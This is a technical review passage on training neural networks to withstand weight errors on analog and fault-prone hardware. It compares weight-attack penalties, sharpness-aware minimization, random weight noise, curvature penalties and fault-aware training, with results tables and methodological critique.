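The gradient of the penalty reaches the weights by two routes, through the intact output and through the attacked one. An attacked weight equals w(1 + b), where b is the relative change that the attack has chosen. Training treats b as fixed, so its gradient through the attacked output includes the factor 1 + b. This is the factor that Ho, Leung and Sum found missing from simple noise injection in RBF networks. Including it lets training reduce relative errors by shrinking the weights that cause them. AWP leaves it out.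 (The published formula for b multiplies the initial random shift by the average direction of the attack steps, where the derivation adds the two. The mistake matters little if the shift is small.)

The divergence, like a rise in cross-entropy, shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Training could therefore lower the penalty without making the network more tolerant of relative errors in its weights.

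Each attack round requires its own gradient, so training takes roughly N times as long as usual.

### Tasks and baselines

Random mismatch was the main test for three of the four tasks. In these, the networks sorted spoken commands into six classes, heart recordings (ECGs) into four, and Fashion-MNIST images into ten kinds of clothing. The clothing classifier was a convolutional network with about 500,000 parameters. For speech and ECGs, Büchel and colleagues used a recurrent *spiking network* with about 65,000 parameters. Its units add up their inputs over time and emit a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The simulations of analog memory used the fourth task, CIFAR-10.

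They compared the penalty with standard training and six other methods. Only noise injection has weight errors as its original target.

| Method | What it does | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Adds relative Gaussian noise of 30% to the weights | Tolerance of weight errors |
| Dropout | Switches off 30% of units at random | Accuracy on new data |
| Entropy-SGD | Seeks broad regions of low loss | Accuracy on new data |
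| AMP | Trains on the loss at attacked weights | Accuracy on new data |
| ABCD | Attacks half of the weights, then trains the other half | Learning from partly labelled data |
| AWP | Attacks weights and inputs | Tolerance of altered inputs |

Büchel and colleagues changed the attacks in AWP and ABCD to scale with each weight, but left AMP's attack unchanged. Entropy-SGD and ABCD did no better than standard training, so the detailed results omit them. The comparison does not include the gradient penalty of Alizadeh and colleagues, the bit error training of Stutz and colleagues, or weight decay as a separate method.

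The table shows average accuracy over 100 random draws of mismatch, at levels of 30% and 70%.

| Training | Clothing, 30% | Clothing, 70% | ECG, 30% | ECG, 70% | Speech, 30% | Speech, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.70 | 36.93 | 92.97 | 58.67 | 72.31 | 40.70 |
| AMP | 83.13 | 36.79 | 92.24 | 56.64 | 73.80 | 42.88 |
| Dropout | 84.94 | 53.91 | 94.85 | 74.24 | 77.18 | 55.96 |
| AWP | 89.88 | 65.38 | 94.60 | 63.44 | 77.47 | 44.83 |
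| Noise only | 91.01 | 78.48 | 98.59 | 80.00 | 78.05 | 49.19 |
| Penalty only | 89.64 | 79.39 | 96.34 | 70.07 | 79.80 | 60.23 |
| Noise and penalty | 91.25 | 84.19 | 98.45 | 82.02 | 79.57 | 58.03 |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy when the weights were intact. The penalty-only networks scored 92.11%, 99.10% and 82.48%, compared with 91.30%, 99.07% and 80.86% for standard training.

The penalty helped just as clearly against deliberate attacks. An attack with ζ = 0.1 cut the standard clothing classifier's accuracy from 91.40% to 17.50%, but a network trained with the penalty fell only from 91.97% to 78.41%. A random perturbation of the same size left the standard classifier at 90.63%. The penalty also gave the best protection when the attack maximized cross-entropy instead of the change in output. This is a fairer test, because AWP trains against cross-entropy attacks and the penalty does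 not.

Büchel and colleagues also computed guarantees for the spiking networks by tracking lower and upper limits for each unit. The new method gave more guaranteed predictions than the others, but only for changes below 0.05% of each weight. The mismatch in the table is hundreds of times larger.

### How much comes from the noise

The last three rows of the results separate the effect of the penalty from that of the noise. At 30% mismatch, the level used for noise injection during training, adding the penalty to the noise changed accuracy by 0.24 points on clothing, −0.14 on ECGs and 1.52 on speech. At 70%, it added 5.71, 2.02 and 8.84 points. The penalty therefore helped mainly when the errors were larger than the training noise. Training with more noise might also help, but the results for these three tasks do not include that comparison.

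Neither method was consistently better when used alone. At 70% mismatch, the penalty was 11 points better on speech, 10 points worse on ECGs and about equal on clothing. Dropout also did well in the spiking networks, where it beat the penalty by 4 points on ECGs and beat noise injection by 7 points on speech, but it lowered clean accuracy on both tasks.

The slopes of the loss follow the same pattern. Büchel and colleagues moved the trained weights in random directions and measured how steeply the test loss changed. Adding the penalty to training with noise reduced the average slope from 0.033 to 0.019 on clothing and from 0.101 to 0.054 on speech. On ECGs the slope barely changed, going from 0.018 to 0.019.

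Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, because the results for each method come from only two trained networks. Büchel and colleagues report very small p-values for the advantage over standard training, but these mostly reflect the 100 draws of mismatch rather than variation between training runs. The methods also used unequal amounts of computation, because most trained for the same number of passes through the data and each pass with the penalty takes several times as long.

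### Simulated phase-change memory

To address the question of noise strength, Büchel and colleagues matched the training noise to the test noise in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They compared a ResNet-32 trained with both the penalty and noise to one trained with noise alone. The network trained with both was consistently more accurate, whether the noise was proportional to each weight or to the largest weight in each filter.

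They then simulated a chip with phase-change memory for up to a year after programming. Two devices store each weight, one for positive and one for negative values. The simulator includes programming noise, read noise, drift and the converters between analog and digital signals. A device's conductance falls over time as

G(t) = G₀ · (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ and ν varies from device to device. Rescaling each layer's output corrects the average decline but leaves the differences between devices.

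These errors do not exactly match the training attack. The simulator's formula gives programming noise of about 0.26 microsiemens (a unit of conductance) for a device set to zero and 1.06 for one set to the maximum of 25. A zero weight therefore gets about a quarter as much noise as the largest weight, whereas a relative attack cannot change it.

The combination nevertheless beat noise injection alone over a wide range of settings. Some of the simulated networks were more accurate than a network trained without noise and run on an ordinary computer, though this took careful tuning of β and the attack size. Both methods used weight decay, so the advantage over noise injection was in addition to any benefit from weight decay.

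The method required a moderate amount of computation. Büchel and colleagues started from a trained network and used three attack rounds per step, but a single round still gave good results.

### Is the worst case the right preparation for random noise?

A network that withstands the worst weight errors within a given limit also withstands typical errors within that limit, because the largest change in output is at least as large as the average change. But Gaussian errors can exceed any such limit. If the limit equals the standard deviation, about a third of the weights will have larger errors.

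Sun and colleagues concluded from their measurements that the loss around a trained network is fairly flat except in a few steep directions. Training against attacks on the weights may mainly flatten the loss in those directions. This would greatly help against an attacker but could do little against random noise, because random errors almost never point that way.

In practice, training against attacks on the weights also protects against random mismatch. The penalty alone raised the clothing classifier's accuracy at 70% random mismatch from 36.93% to 79.39%. Wu, Xia and Wang found that training with attacks of 0.5% of each layer's size made the loss about as flat in random directions as training with random perturbations of 100%. Random perturbations of up to 30% barely improved robustness to altered images, and perturbations of 60% or more reduced it.

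But training on the worst case does not reliably protect the chips with the most harmful weight errors. At 70% mismatch, the clothing classifier had nearly the same average accuracy with the penalty as with the noise, but its lowest accuracy in any draw was 59.15% with the penalty, 69.67% with the noise and 74.25% with both. On speech, the penalty alone gave the best result, with a lowest accuracy of 45.49%, compared with 30.47% with the noise and 32.19% with both.

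It is also unclear whether the attack itself is responsible for the gains. The penalty introduced both a search for harmful errors and a comparison of the outputs before and after them. Büchel and colleagues did not test the comparison with random errors in place of the attack, an alternative that would take less computation because it needs no search. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) describes a similar method, Noisy Machines, which combines Gaussian weight noise with knowledge distillation, where a network learns to reproduce the outputs of another.

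Conversely, methods such as training on random noise can raise average accuracy on analog hardware but be surprisingly ineffective in the worst case, according to *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (2026). The paper searches for the most damaging combination of errors that can remain after *write-verify*, in which the hardware checks each programmed device and keeps its error within a limit. It argues that rare combinations can account for most of the risk in safety-critical uses.

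If the errors in the weights are independent, the exact worst case occurs only when a huge number of them combine in the most damaging way, so probably none of the 10,000 random draws by Sun and colleagues came near it. A manufacturer therefore has more reason to worry about the worst chip in a thousand than about the worst chip imaginable. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* proposes training for a more realistic worst case with right-censored noise, which is random noise with every value above a chosen limit set to that limit.

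## 2021 to 2026: sharpness-aware minimization and random weight noise put to the test

In February 2026, Jacobson and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to tolerate random weight errors. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains against harmful weight changes, while random weight perturbation (RWP) trains with random ones. Both steer training toward *flat minima*, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Neither adds an explicit penalty to the loss, and researchers developed SAM for a different purpose.

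### How SAM and RWP take a step

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM to raise accuracy on new data. The method is based on a theorem that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. SAM minimizes that highest training loss and uses ordinary weight decay in place of the added term.

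Finding the highest nearby loss exactly is impractical, so SAM estimates it from the slopes:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Move to w + ρg/‖g‖, a step of length ρ in the steepest uphill direction.
3. Compute the gradient there and apply it to the original weights w.

This is the update that Sun and colleagues used against weight attacks, with α = 1 and a limit on the length of the whole perturbation. But Foret and colleagues measured accuracy with intact weights. In one wide residual network, SAM reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 16.1% to 12.8%. Each SAM step takes two gradient computations, so they allowed the networks trained without SAM twice as many passes through the data. SAM leaves out the second derivatives in the exact derivative of the highest nearby loss. Including them made the results worse in a first experiment.

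RWP replaces SAM's uphill move with a random draw, so it needs only one gradient per step. Engineers adopted it early for analog chips. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) describes adding noise to the weights at every forward pass during training, scaled to match the hardware's errors. RWP has a weaker record than SAM at improving clean accuracy, and Jacobson and colleagues describe that benefit as inconsistent.

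The two-weight network with u = 2, v = 1 and a desired output of 3 shows how SAM's and RWP's updates differ. Its ordinary gradient is (−1, −2). With ρ = 0.1, SAM moves the weights to about 1.96 and 0.91, where the gradient is (−1.11, −2.38). The difference from the ordinary gradient is roughly ρ times (−1.34, −4.02), the gradient of the L2 gradient penalty, so SAM approximates that penalty without second derivatives. If RWP raises or lowers each weight by 0.1 at random, its gradient averages (−0.98, −1.99) over the four possible draws. The difference from the ordinary gradient, (0.02, 0.01), is the slope of the curvature term, which pulls both weights slightly toward zero.

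At a minimum of the loss, the slopes are zero, so the effect of a small weight error depends on curvature. A random perturbation of typical length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the average curvature over all directions, while the worst perturbation of that length raises it by about ½ρ² times the largest curvature. If the largest curvature is small, the average is small too, so SAM might also help against small random noise, which it was not designed for. RWP targets the average directly. This approximation fails for large noise, where only experiments can show which method is better.

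### SAM against RWP on CIFAR-100

Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers for 200 passes through CIFAR-100. They tested them with Gaussian noise scaled to the largest weight in each filter, so noise of 0.05 has a standard deviation of 5% of that weight. For each setting, they averaged the results over three trained networks and ten noise samples. Their printed formula mistakenly multiplies the variance by the largest weight instead of its square. Taken literally, that formula would let a network reduce the relative noise by enlarging its weights, which the accompanying text rules out.

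The table shows test accuracy for standard training and for the best setting of each method at each noise level.

| Test noise | Standard | Best RWP (training noise) | Best SAM (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% | 78.96% (0.03) | 81.15% (0.2) |
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 77.65% (0.05) | 79.12% (0.3) |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 76.26% (0.05) | 76.82% (0.3) |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 71.04% (0.06) | 66.51% (0.3) |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 61.36% (0.08) | 53.61% (0.2) |

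SAM was better against small noise and RWP against large noise. The same pattern held for residual networks with 9, 34 and 50 layers, for three wide residual networks, and when the test noise followed a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a Gaussian. Against Laplace noise, training with Laplace instead of Gaussian noise improved the best RWP result by less than 0.4 points at any noise level, so knowing the exact shape of the hardware's errors helps only a little.

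SAM leads at 0.02 because its clean accuracy is higher, though it is no more tolerant of noise than RWP at that level. The SAM network in that row scored 80.27% with intact weights and lost 1.15 points to the noise, while the RWP network scored 78.69% and lost 1.04. The standard network lost 2.07 points, about twice as much as either. At 0.07, the best SAM network lost 27.5 points and the best RWP network lost 15.7.

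All the networks, including the standard ones, used weight decay and label smoothing. The gains are therefore in addition to those of the generic regularizers, but the experiment cannot show how much either regularizer contributed. For each network, Jacobson and colleagues kept the version from the epoch with the highest perturbed test accuracy. Choosing on test images makes the figures somewhat optimistic. Picking the best epoch also favours standard training and SAM, whose perturbed accuracy peaks before training ends and then declines. With strong RWP noise, perturbed accuracy keeps rising until it levels off, so the choice of epoch matters less.

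RWP had its own advantage because its training noise scaled with the weights in each filter, just as the test noise did, whereas SAM limited only the total length of its step. A scaled version of SAM, such as ASAM, would have made the comparison more even. But SAM used about twice as much computation for the same number of passes.

The study compares a generic regularizer with noise tailored to the expected errors. It does not test the kind of penalty that Tsai and colleagues proposed, a gradient penalty, or the output-change penalty of 2021, so it leaves open whether a tailored penalty would beat either method.

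### Why stronger training noise can help

Jacobson and colleagues found that training with more noise than the network faced in testing worked better, at every test level, than the usual practice of matching the training noise to the noise expected from the hardware. On CIFAR-100, the advantage over matched noise was 0.01 points at a test noise of 0.02, 0.61 at 0.05 and 1.97 at 0.07. The best training noise for a test noise of 0.07 was 0.08, the strongest they tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

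The effect was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With test noise of 0.05, networks trained with the same amount of noise classified 78.81% of the training images and 48.54% of the test images correctly. Networks trained with noise of 0.08 classified fewer training images correctly (68.47%) but more test images (54.26%). The stronger noise reduced overfitting, which suggests that part of the gain from training with weight noise is ordinary regularization.

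Their theoretical argument has two steps. First, more noise raises the expected loss wherever the total curvature is positive, so any upper limit on the test loss at a high noise level also holds at a lower one. Second, a known result from *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds the average test loss of a randomly perturbed network, supplies such a limit. If the training noise s exceeds the test noise, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

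expected test loss ≤ expected training loss at noise s + √{[¼k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(ks²)) + ¼ + ln(n/δ) + 2 ln(6n + 3k)]/(n − 1)},

where k is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. Raising s increases the training loss but shrinks the square root. If the second effect is larger, stronger noise gives a lower limit.

The formula shows why a trade-off might exist, but it can't be used to find the best noise level. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 has about 11.2 million weights, and the training set has 50,000 images. Even with noise as large as a typical weight, the square-root term is about 6.2, which is more than the cross-entropy of guessing at random among 100 classes (4.6). When the limit is this loose, reducing it does not guarantee a lower loss. The Tiny-ImageNet results are much better evidence.

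### Why SAM fell behind at high noise

The best ρ for SAM was 0.2 or 0.3 at every level of test noise, so SAM did not benefit from stronger training perturbations as the errors grew. At a test noise of 0.07, ρ = 0.8 reduced accuracy to 19.02%, far below that of standard training.

Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients. Throughout training, the gradients SAM computed at the shifted weights were much smaller than RWP's, and the weights travelled a far shorter total distance. A long uphill step quickly steers training into flat regions, where gradients are small. Each update then moves the weights very little, and training stalls before the loss is low. The problem is worst early on, when the learning rate is highest and updates would normally be largest.

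Jacobson and colleagues' remedy is to start without any perturbation and increase it gradually. In the better of two schedules, the standard deviation of the RWP noise rises linearly with the step number until it reaches its maximum. At a test noise of 0.07, this raised accuracy from 61.36% to 65.27% for RWP and from 53.61% to 60.24% for SAM. They tried nine combinations of ramp length and maximum strength for each method. All nine for SAM and eight for RWP beat the best constant setting. At a test noise of 0.02, accuracy improved by less than one percentage point for both methods.

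The ramp raised SAM's best ρ from 0.3 to 1.0, as expected if early stalling had kept it low. On Tiny-ImageNet, it also raised SAM's training accuracy under noise of 0.05 from 12.82% to 51.64%, so it improved the fit itself. But stalling cannot fully explain SAM's lower accuracy, because even with the ramp SAM trailed RWP by five points at the highest noise on CIFAR-100.

Another cause may be that SAM's gradient keeps pointing partly in the same direction as the ordinary gradient. Jacobson and colleagues measured the angle between each method's gradient and the ordinary one during training. With strong RWP noise, the two were nearly perpendicular by the end, but with SAM at moderate ρ they still overlapped substantially. Further training with SAM therefore still moves the network toward the sort of minimum that standard training finds, which is consistent with the late decline in SAM's perturbed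 accuracy.

### Two simulated chips

In real devices, noise depends on the stored value in a more complicated way than it did in these tests. Jacobson and colleagues therefore ran the trained CIFAR-100 networks in a simulator that used programming errors measured in two kinds of memory. RRAM stores a weight as the resistance of a thin film, and SONOS is a form of flash memory that traps charge. The overall error was about ten times larger for RRAM.

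| Training | RRAM | SONOS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.61% | 79.31% |
| Best constant SAM | 68.42% | 80.28% |
| SAM with ramp | 66.16% | 80.84% |
| Best constant RWP | 73.96% | 78.95% |
| RWP with ramp | 74.33% | 78.89% |

RWP recovered more than eight points in the RRAM results, compared with fewer than three for SAM, which confirms that RWP is the better choice for large errors.

The SONOS column hardly tests robustness, because the standard network scored 79.31% on the simulated chip, the same as with intact weights. SAM scored higher because it is more accurate even with intact weights, and RWP slightly reduced accuracy. An engineer with hardware this precise would have no reason to train with weight noise.

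The ramp was also less useful here than in the noise tests. It helped RWP on RRAM and SAM on SONOS, but made SAM worse on RRAM and left RWP on SONOS almost unchanged. Jacobson and colleagues say the ramp improved performance on both devices, but this is true only for the better method on each device.

### Weight decay and curvature

Every run in that study used weight decay, and the comparison by Tsai and colleagues did not isolate its effect either. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating it. The paper proposed a tailored penalty on the trace of the Hessian and compared it with weight decay, SAM and AdaHessian, a training method that uses curvature to set its step sizes.

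The method estimates the trace of the Hessian H without building the full matrix. It computes Σᵢⱼ vᵢHᵢⱼvⱼ for a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1. Every diagonal entry counts once because vᵢ² = 1, and the other entries average to zero. The method adds this estimate to the loss when the curvature on a batch is higher than a running reference value. The table shows accuracy and the measured trace for networks trained five times with each method.

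| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST trace | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.90% | 124 | 92.43% | 3,809 |
| Weight decay | 97.30% | 128 | 91.72% | 4,117 |
| SAM | 97.15% | 134 | 92.15% | 3,677 |
| AdaHessian | 98.88% | 127 | 92.68% | 3,718 |
| Trace penalty | 98.92% | 87 | 92.71% | 2,730 |

Only the trace penalty clearly reduced the trace, though the standard deviations were large: 39 to 75 on MNIST and roughly 760 to 1,030 on CIFAR-10. Weight decay and SAM lowered accuracy on MNIST by more than 1.5 points, which suggests their strengths were poorly chosen.

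Shrinking the weights before batch normalization raises the curvature without changing the output, so a higher trace under weight decay does not prove that the network is more fragile to relative errors. Similarly, a penalty on the trace can lower it by enlarging those weights, without making the network more robust to relative errors.

Pranto and colleagues also flipped every bit of a small MNIST network, one at a time, and counted the vulnerable parameters by the same 10% criterion as Hong and colleagues. The share of vulnerable parameters was 48.3% with standard training, 48.6% with SAM and 38.8% with the trace penalty. With HERO, an earlier method that trains for robustness to small weight changes, it was 47.0%. They did not test weight decay in this experiment.

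The improvement is puzzling because the damaging flips multiply a weight by 2¹²⁸, and curvature describes only the effect of small changes. The penalty may work indirectly, for example by changing how many weights are positive or how many units stay off, but Pranto and colleagues did not test this. They found similar reductions of 6.5 to 6.8 points in a CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks. With the penalty, a search that repeatedly flips the most damaging bit needed 31 flips instead of 13 to disable a ResNet-18, and 29 instead of 11 to disable a ResNet-50. The full penalty made CIFAR-10 training ten times slower, but applying it only to the last layers of a ResNet-50 added 18% to the training time.

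### Dropout and batch normalization

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) point out in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* that dropout is a form of relative noise. If a unit has output h and dropout removes it with probability p, the average squared error is ph². In the usual version, which rescales the surviving units to keep the average output unchanged, dropping 30% of the units has the same variance as relative noise with a standard deviation of about 65%. This may be why, in the 2021 tests by Büchel, Faber and Muir, 30% dropout beat 30% weight noise on speech when the chip's errors reached 70%. Cheney and colleagues suspected that dropout protected AlexNet's dense layers, but they had no network without dropout for comparison.

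Qian and colleagues derived a penalty for noise proportional to each unit's output. Summed over all layers, it is

Σ wⱼᵢ²hᵢ²,

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j. They studied noise in the units, but independent relative errors in the weights add exactly the same expected squared error to the next layer's sums. The penalty is the multilayer counterpart of the feature-weighted decay from the RBF studies.

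They compared the tailored penalty with weight decay on a regression task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depends on a single input. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units, and the test added 10% relative noise to the units. With little training data, weight decay did as well or better. With enough data, the tailored penalty gave a lower error, and its networks separated into four independent channels. Weight decay left the channels mixed, so errors in one input's channel could affect outputs that did not depend on that input. Few practical tasks split into independent parts like this, and the amount of data needed for the separation grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Still, the result shows that training with a penalty matched to the noise can produce robust solutions that weight decay misses.

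The effect of batch normalization depends on the type of noise. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained with additive noise learn larger weights, which makes the signal larger relative to the noise. Batch normalization suppresses this defense because it removes the scale of the activations. Networks trained with multiplicative noise instead learn activations that cluster around two values, so that a moderate error does not make one value look like the other. This defense depends on batch normalization.

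Batch normalization introduces its own weakness to flipped bits. Its scale factors were again the most sensitive parameters in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025). A designer therefore cannot rely on batch normalization to protect against every kind of noise, and test results for one kind are weak evidence about the others.

### A penalty built around the storage format

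Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, designed a penalty for 8-bit weights that share one scale per layer. Because flipping the highest bit moves every weight in a layer by the same amount, the damage is, to first order,

dᵢ = |gᵢ| · Δ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for that weight and Δ is the size of the jump in its layer. In a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 1% of the weights carried about a fifth of the total damage.

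Their loss has a term for each factor. The *tail term* is the average damage of the top 1% of weights, and training reduces it by lowering those weights' slopes. The *range term*, a softer version of weight clipping, penalizes any weight larger than the 99th percentile of its layer, which narrows the range and shrinks the jump. Ten passes of fine-tuning with both terms take about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

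Rahaman and Bhunia flipped real bits and measured the rise in loss to find out which term matters. The middle column of numbers gives the share of weights above a damage threshold, set so that 1% of the standard network's weights exceed it.

| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Weights above threshold | Loss increase per flip, worst 100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 1.00% | 0.031 |
| Squared gradient norm | 94.5% | 0.64% | 0.026 |
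| Tail term only, ten times stronger | 94.1% | 0.35% | 0.031 |
| Range term only | 95.1% | 0.13% | 0.012 |
| Both terms | 94.9% | 0.11% | 0.009 |

The range term accounted for most of the improvement. The tail term on its own made the network three times safer according to the formula, but errors in the worst weights did as much damage as before. The formula is based on slopes, so reducing the slopes evidently lowered its estimate of the damage without making those weights harmless. Studies of any gradient penalty in this field therefore have to damage the weights and measure the result, because the penalized quantity can fall when the real damage does not.

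Without error correction, flipping 50 to 100 bits chosen by a search for damaging ones reduced every network to guessing, even those trained with the full penalty. Rahaman and Bhunia then assumed that an error-correcting code repairs any flip in the most sensitive 1% of the weights. With that code, the standard network failed at 200 flips, and so did networks trained with piecewise clustering or the trace penalty of Pranto and colleagues. Training with the full penalty left so few dangerous weights that the code could cover them, and accuracy stayed at 94% after 300 flips in all three training runs and after 500 in two of them.

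All four published defences in that comparison address bit flips. A run with plain weight clipping would have been especially informative, because the range term resembles clipping and accounts for most of the gain.

### Training with injected bit flips

A simpler approach, *fault-aware training*, flips bits during training and leaves the loss function unchanged. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) applied it to two networks for chips exposed to radiation: a small convolutional network for MNIST and MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Before each forward pass, they flipped a fixed number of bits chosen at random from the 8-bit inputs, weights and outputs of all the layers.

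Fault-aware training tripled the number of faults MobileNetV2 could tolerate before losing 1% of its accuracy, and raised that number by over 50% for the MNIST network. Accuracy without faults did not change. Each network was tested with the same number of faults it was trained with, so the experiment does not show how well a trained network tolerates a different fault rate.

The method could not handle the most dangerous faults, which occur in the biases and the running sums inside each layer. These are 32-bit integers, and a flip in one of their high bits produces an enormous value, which made training unstable because the program was adjusting the scale of the 8-bit format at the same time. Vinck and colleagues therefore assumed that the hardware protects the 32-bit numbers, so the threefold gain applies only to chips with that protection.

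Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, object that fault-aware training requires retraining the whole network, which uses a lot of energy for large models and prevents engineers from deploying an already validated network as it is. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second, small network to recognize suspicious patterns in the classifier's scores. The second network detected single errors with over 90% accuracy. Detection is enough when the system can repeat the calculation or reload the weights, but a chip whose weights are permanently imprecise needs a network that tolerates the errors.

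### Language models on analog chips

Retraining is hardest to justify for large language models, because their original training can involve trillions of words. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for adapting existing models to noisy analog hardware. The models tested included Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, two small instruction-following models. Under simulated analog noise, the adapted models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations on ordinary hardware. Without adaptation, such models perform worse than this on analog chips. The adapted models also tolerated rounding for low-precision digital chips, although they weren't trained for that purpose.

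The lead author had also led the 2021 work on the output-change penalty, but the newer method trains with random noise instead of searching for harmful weight changes, so each step avoids the extra gradient computations of that search. It combines the noise with knowledge distillation from a digital teacher, repeated weight clipping, and rounding of each layer's inputs and outputs. *ECRAM Switching-Curve-Aware Analog Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models* borrows these three techniques for another type of device. Distillation is similar to the 2021 penalty in that it trains the noisy model to match the outputs of an intact one.

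Li, Wu and Chen (2026) reduce retraining further in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*. They leave the original weights fixed on the analog arrays and train only small additional matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation. They also reshape the inputs to reduce multiplication errors, and accumulate small weight updates until they are large enough for the devices to register. The method improved fine-tuning under noise for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Earlier analog studies had mostly stopped at 1 to 3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*.

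The type of model can matter as much as the training. Most language models write one word fragment at a time and never revise it, so an error caused by noise affects everything that follows. Diffusion language models start with a masked text and fill it in over several rounds. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models running on a cluster of 16 analog chips tolerated weight noise 1.4 to 3 times larger than conventional language models did. They ruled out noise averaging out over the rounds as the cause, and attributed the gain to diffusion models fixing each word later, when more of the context is settled.

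None of these adaptations for analog chips adds a tailored penalty to the loss. The closest work on language models that does is by Rahaman and Bhunia, whose penalty targets flipped bits. In a preliminary test on three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, it reduced the number of highly sensitive weights by a factor of at least 1.7, compared with 5 to 13 in their image classifiers.
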